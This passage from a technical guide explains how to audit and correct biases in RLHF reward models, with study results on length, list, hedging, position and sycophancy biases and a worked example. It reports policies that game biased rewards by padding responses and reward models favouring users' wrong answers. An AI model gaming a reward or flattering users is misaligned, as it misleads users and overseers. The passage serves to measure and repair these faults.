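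A model that often disagrees with people isn't necessarily biased. If people split almost evenly on agreeable responses for reasons no model could predict, even an unbiased model would disagree with them about half of the time. The clearer evidence of a difference is that the AI judges chose the agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

The same study shows why developers should repeat the test after a correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted property. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement. Average RewardBench scores barely changed, so those scores would not have shown the improvements or the apparent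 overcorrections. The rise for agreement may not be harmful, though, because the human majority could have favored flattery too much.

Fein and colleagues checked their five reward models against known correct answers, so the test did not rely on human taste. The table gives the size of each bias before their correction.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is verbose | Loss of accuracy when it is hedged | Preference for the user's wrong answer | Accuracy gap between options listed first and last |
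|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34 points | 9 points | 63% | 37 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −12 | 31 | 43% | 4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −14 | 23 | 24% | 8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25 | 23 | 58% | 18 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −8 | 27 | 31% | 24 |

The length and list-order columns use school mathematics questions, and the other two combine several sets of questions. The sycophancy test included only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the user's answer 99.6% of the time when that answer was right and 58% when it was wrong. DeBERTa's figures were 60% and 63%, so its errors may reflect difficulty with the question as much as a bias toward agreeing with the user.

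The three Skywork models shared a training pipeline but still differed considerably, so a developer can't infer the biases of a new reward model from an audit of a related one.

### Careful labels and swapped inputs

Single-property pairs are artificial, so the next test uses ordinary responses with more careful labels. Annotators should check claims and take time over close cases, and the order in which they see the two responses should be balanced. The developer can then predict their choices from the reward model's score gap and the difference in length between the responses.

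Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.5 for each unit of length, and the careful annotators' own length bias is only 0.1. Their log-odds equal the reward model's score gap minus 0.4 for each unit of difference in length. A regression would give length a weight of −0.4, which measures how much the reward overrates length by the careful annotators' standard. The test can't detect the annotators' own bias of 0.1. If differences in quality and length are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, about 600 comparisons give the length weight a standard error of 0.1.

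A model that takes both responses in order also needs a swap test on its outputs, and its position effect is calculated the same way as an annotator's. It can pass this test even if its training labels favored one kind of response because of its slot, but the careful labels can reveal that advantage. Models that score one response at a time need the careful labels but not the swap test.

### Generating from the policy

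Tests on fixed responses can miss what happens when a policy optimizes the reward. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

In NVIDIA's experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to gain reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and as a better guide to performance in best-of-N selection than in reinforcement learning.

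The developer should train a model or select responses with both the original and the corrected reward, at several optimization strengths. For each combination, they should generate responses to new prompts and record length, format, agreement with false beliefs and stated confidence. They can measure agreement with the test by Sharma and colleagues, which Gaebler and colleagues used, where the user first says whether they like a text. Someone other than the original annotators should judge quality, preferably with facts to check, because an AI judge with the same length bias would also favor padded responses.

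Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing the two trained policies on true quality and on every relevant unwanted property is enough to tell a repair from overcorrection or reward bias substitution. Real tests only approximate this comparison, since true quality is hidden and the list of properties may be incomplete. They recommend reporting the scale of the reward before and after correction and using at least two starting policies from different model families. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed. For twelve of them, the papers reported better quality on the policy's own responses but didn't track the other properties adequately.

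In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the final layer of a reward model to reduce its dependence on properties such as length and confidence. On comparisons where style conflicted with human preference, five released reward models averaged 33% accuracy before the edit and 51% after it. They then trained two policies with the original and edited versions of one of these reward models, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses.

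| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

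Both policies produced shorter and less sycophantic responses under the edited reward, with no meaningful loss of judged quality. This is encouraging, but the result depends on a single AI judge, and the measures leave out expressed confidence, which rose under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

### Reading a mixed result

In an invented example, a developer corrects a reward model for length. Its held-out accuracy falls from 70% to 68%, and its average score gap on pairs that differ only in length falls from 0.49 to 0.05.

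The fall in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance if the test set is large. If the ranking changes in one pair out of ten, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 pairs and about 1.4 with 500. With 500 pairs, the developer would need more data before interpreting the fall.

With β = 5, a policy that starts with equal shares of long and short responses would write long ones 92% of the time under the old length gap and 56% under the new, smaller one. But the correction may have shrunk every score. If the gap on pairs that differ only in correctness also fell by nine tenths, from 0.99 to 0.10, the reward would favour length as much as before relative to correctness. Raising β to restore the effect of correctness would then restore the length bias too.

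If the correctness gap hasn't shrunk in this way, these further results would help to distinguish repair from damage:

| Further test | Result that suggests repair | Result that suggests damage |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, split by length | Down 10 points where annotators chose the longer response, up 9 where they chose the shorter | Down 2 points in both groups |
| Score gap on correctness-only pairs | Still about 0.99 | Down to 0.60 |
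| Accuracy on careful, order-balanced labels | Up from 70% to 73% | Down from 70% to 67% |
| Policy's responses | Shorter, with equal or better judged quality and no rise in confidence or agreement | Shorter, with more factual errors |

The split in the first row produces the two-point fall if annotators chose the longer response in 58% of pairs. This check is the easiest to run, but it still uses the biased labels, so the careful labels and the policy's responses should count for more. If they conflict, the developer should look at the results by type of prompt. A correction might improve answers to short factual questions but remove steps from answers to people who asked for a full explanation. The developer should then keep the correction for the factual questions and weaken it for the requests for explanation.
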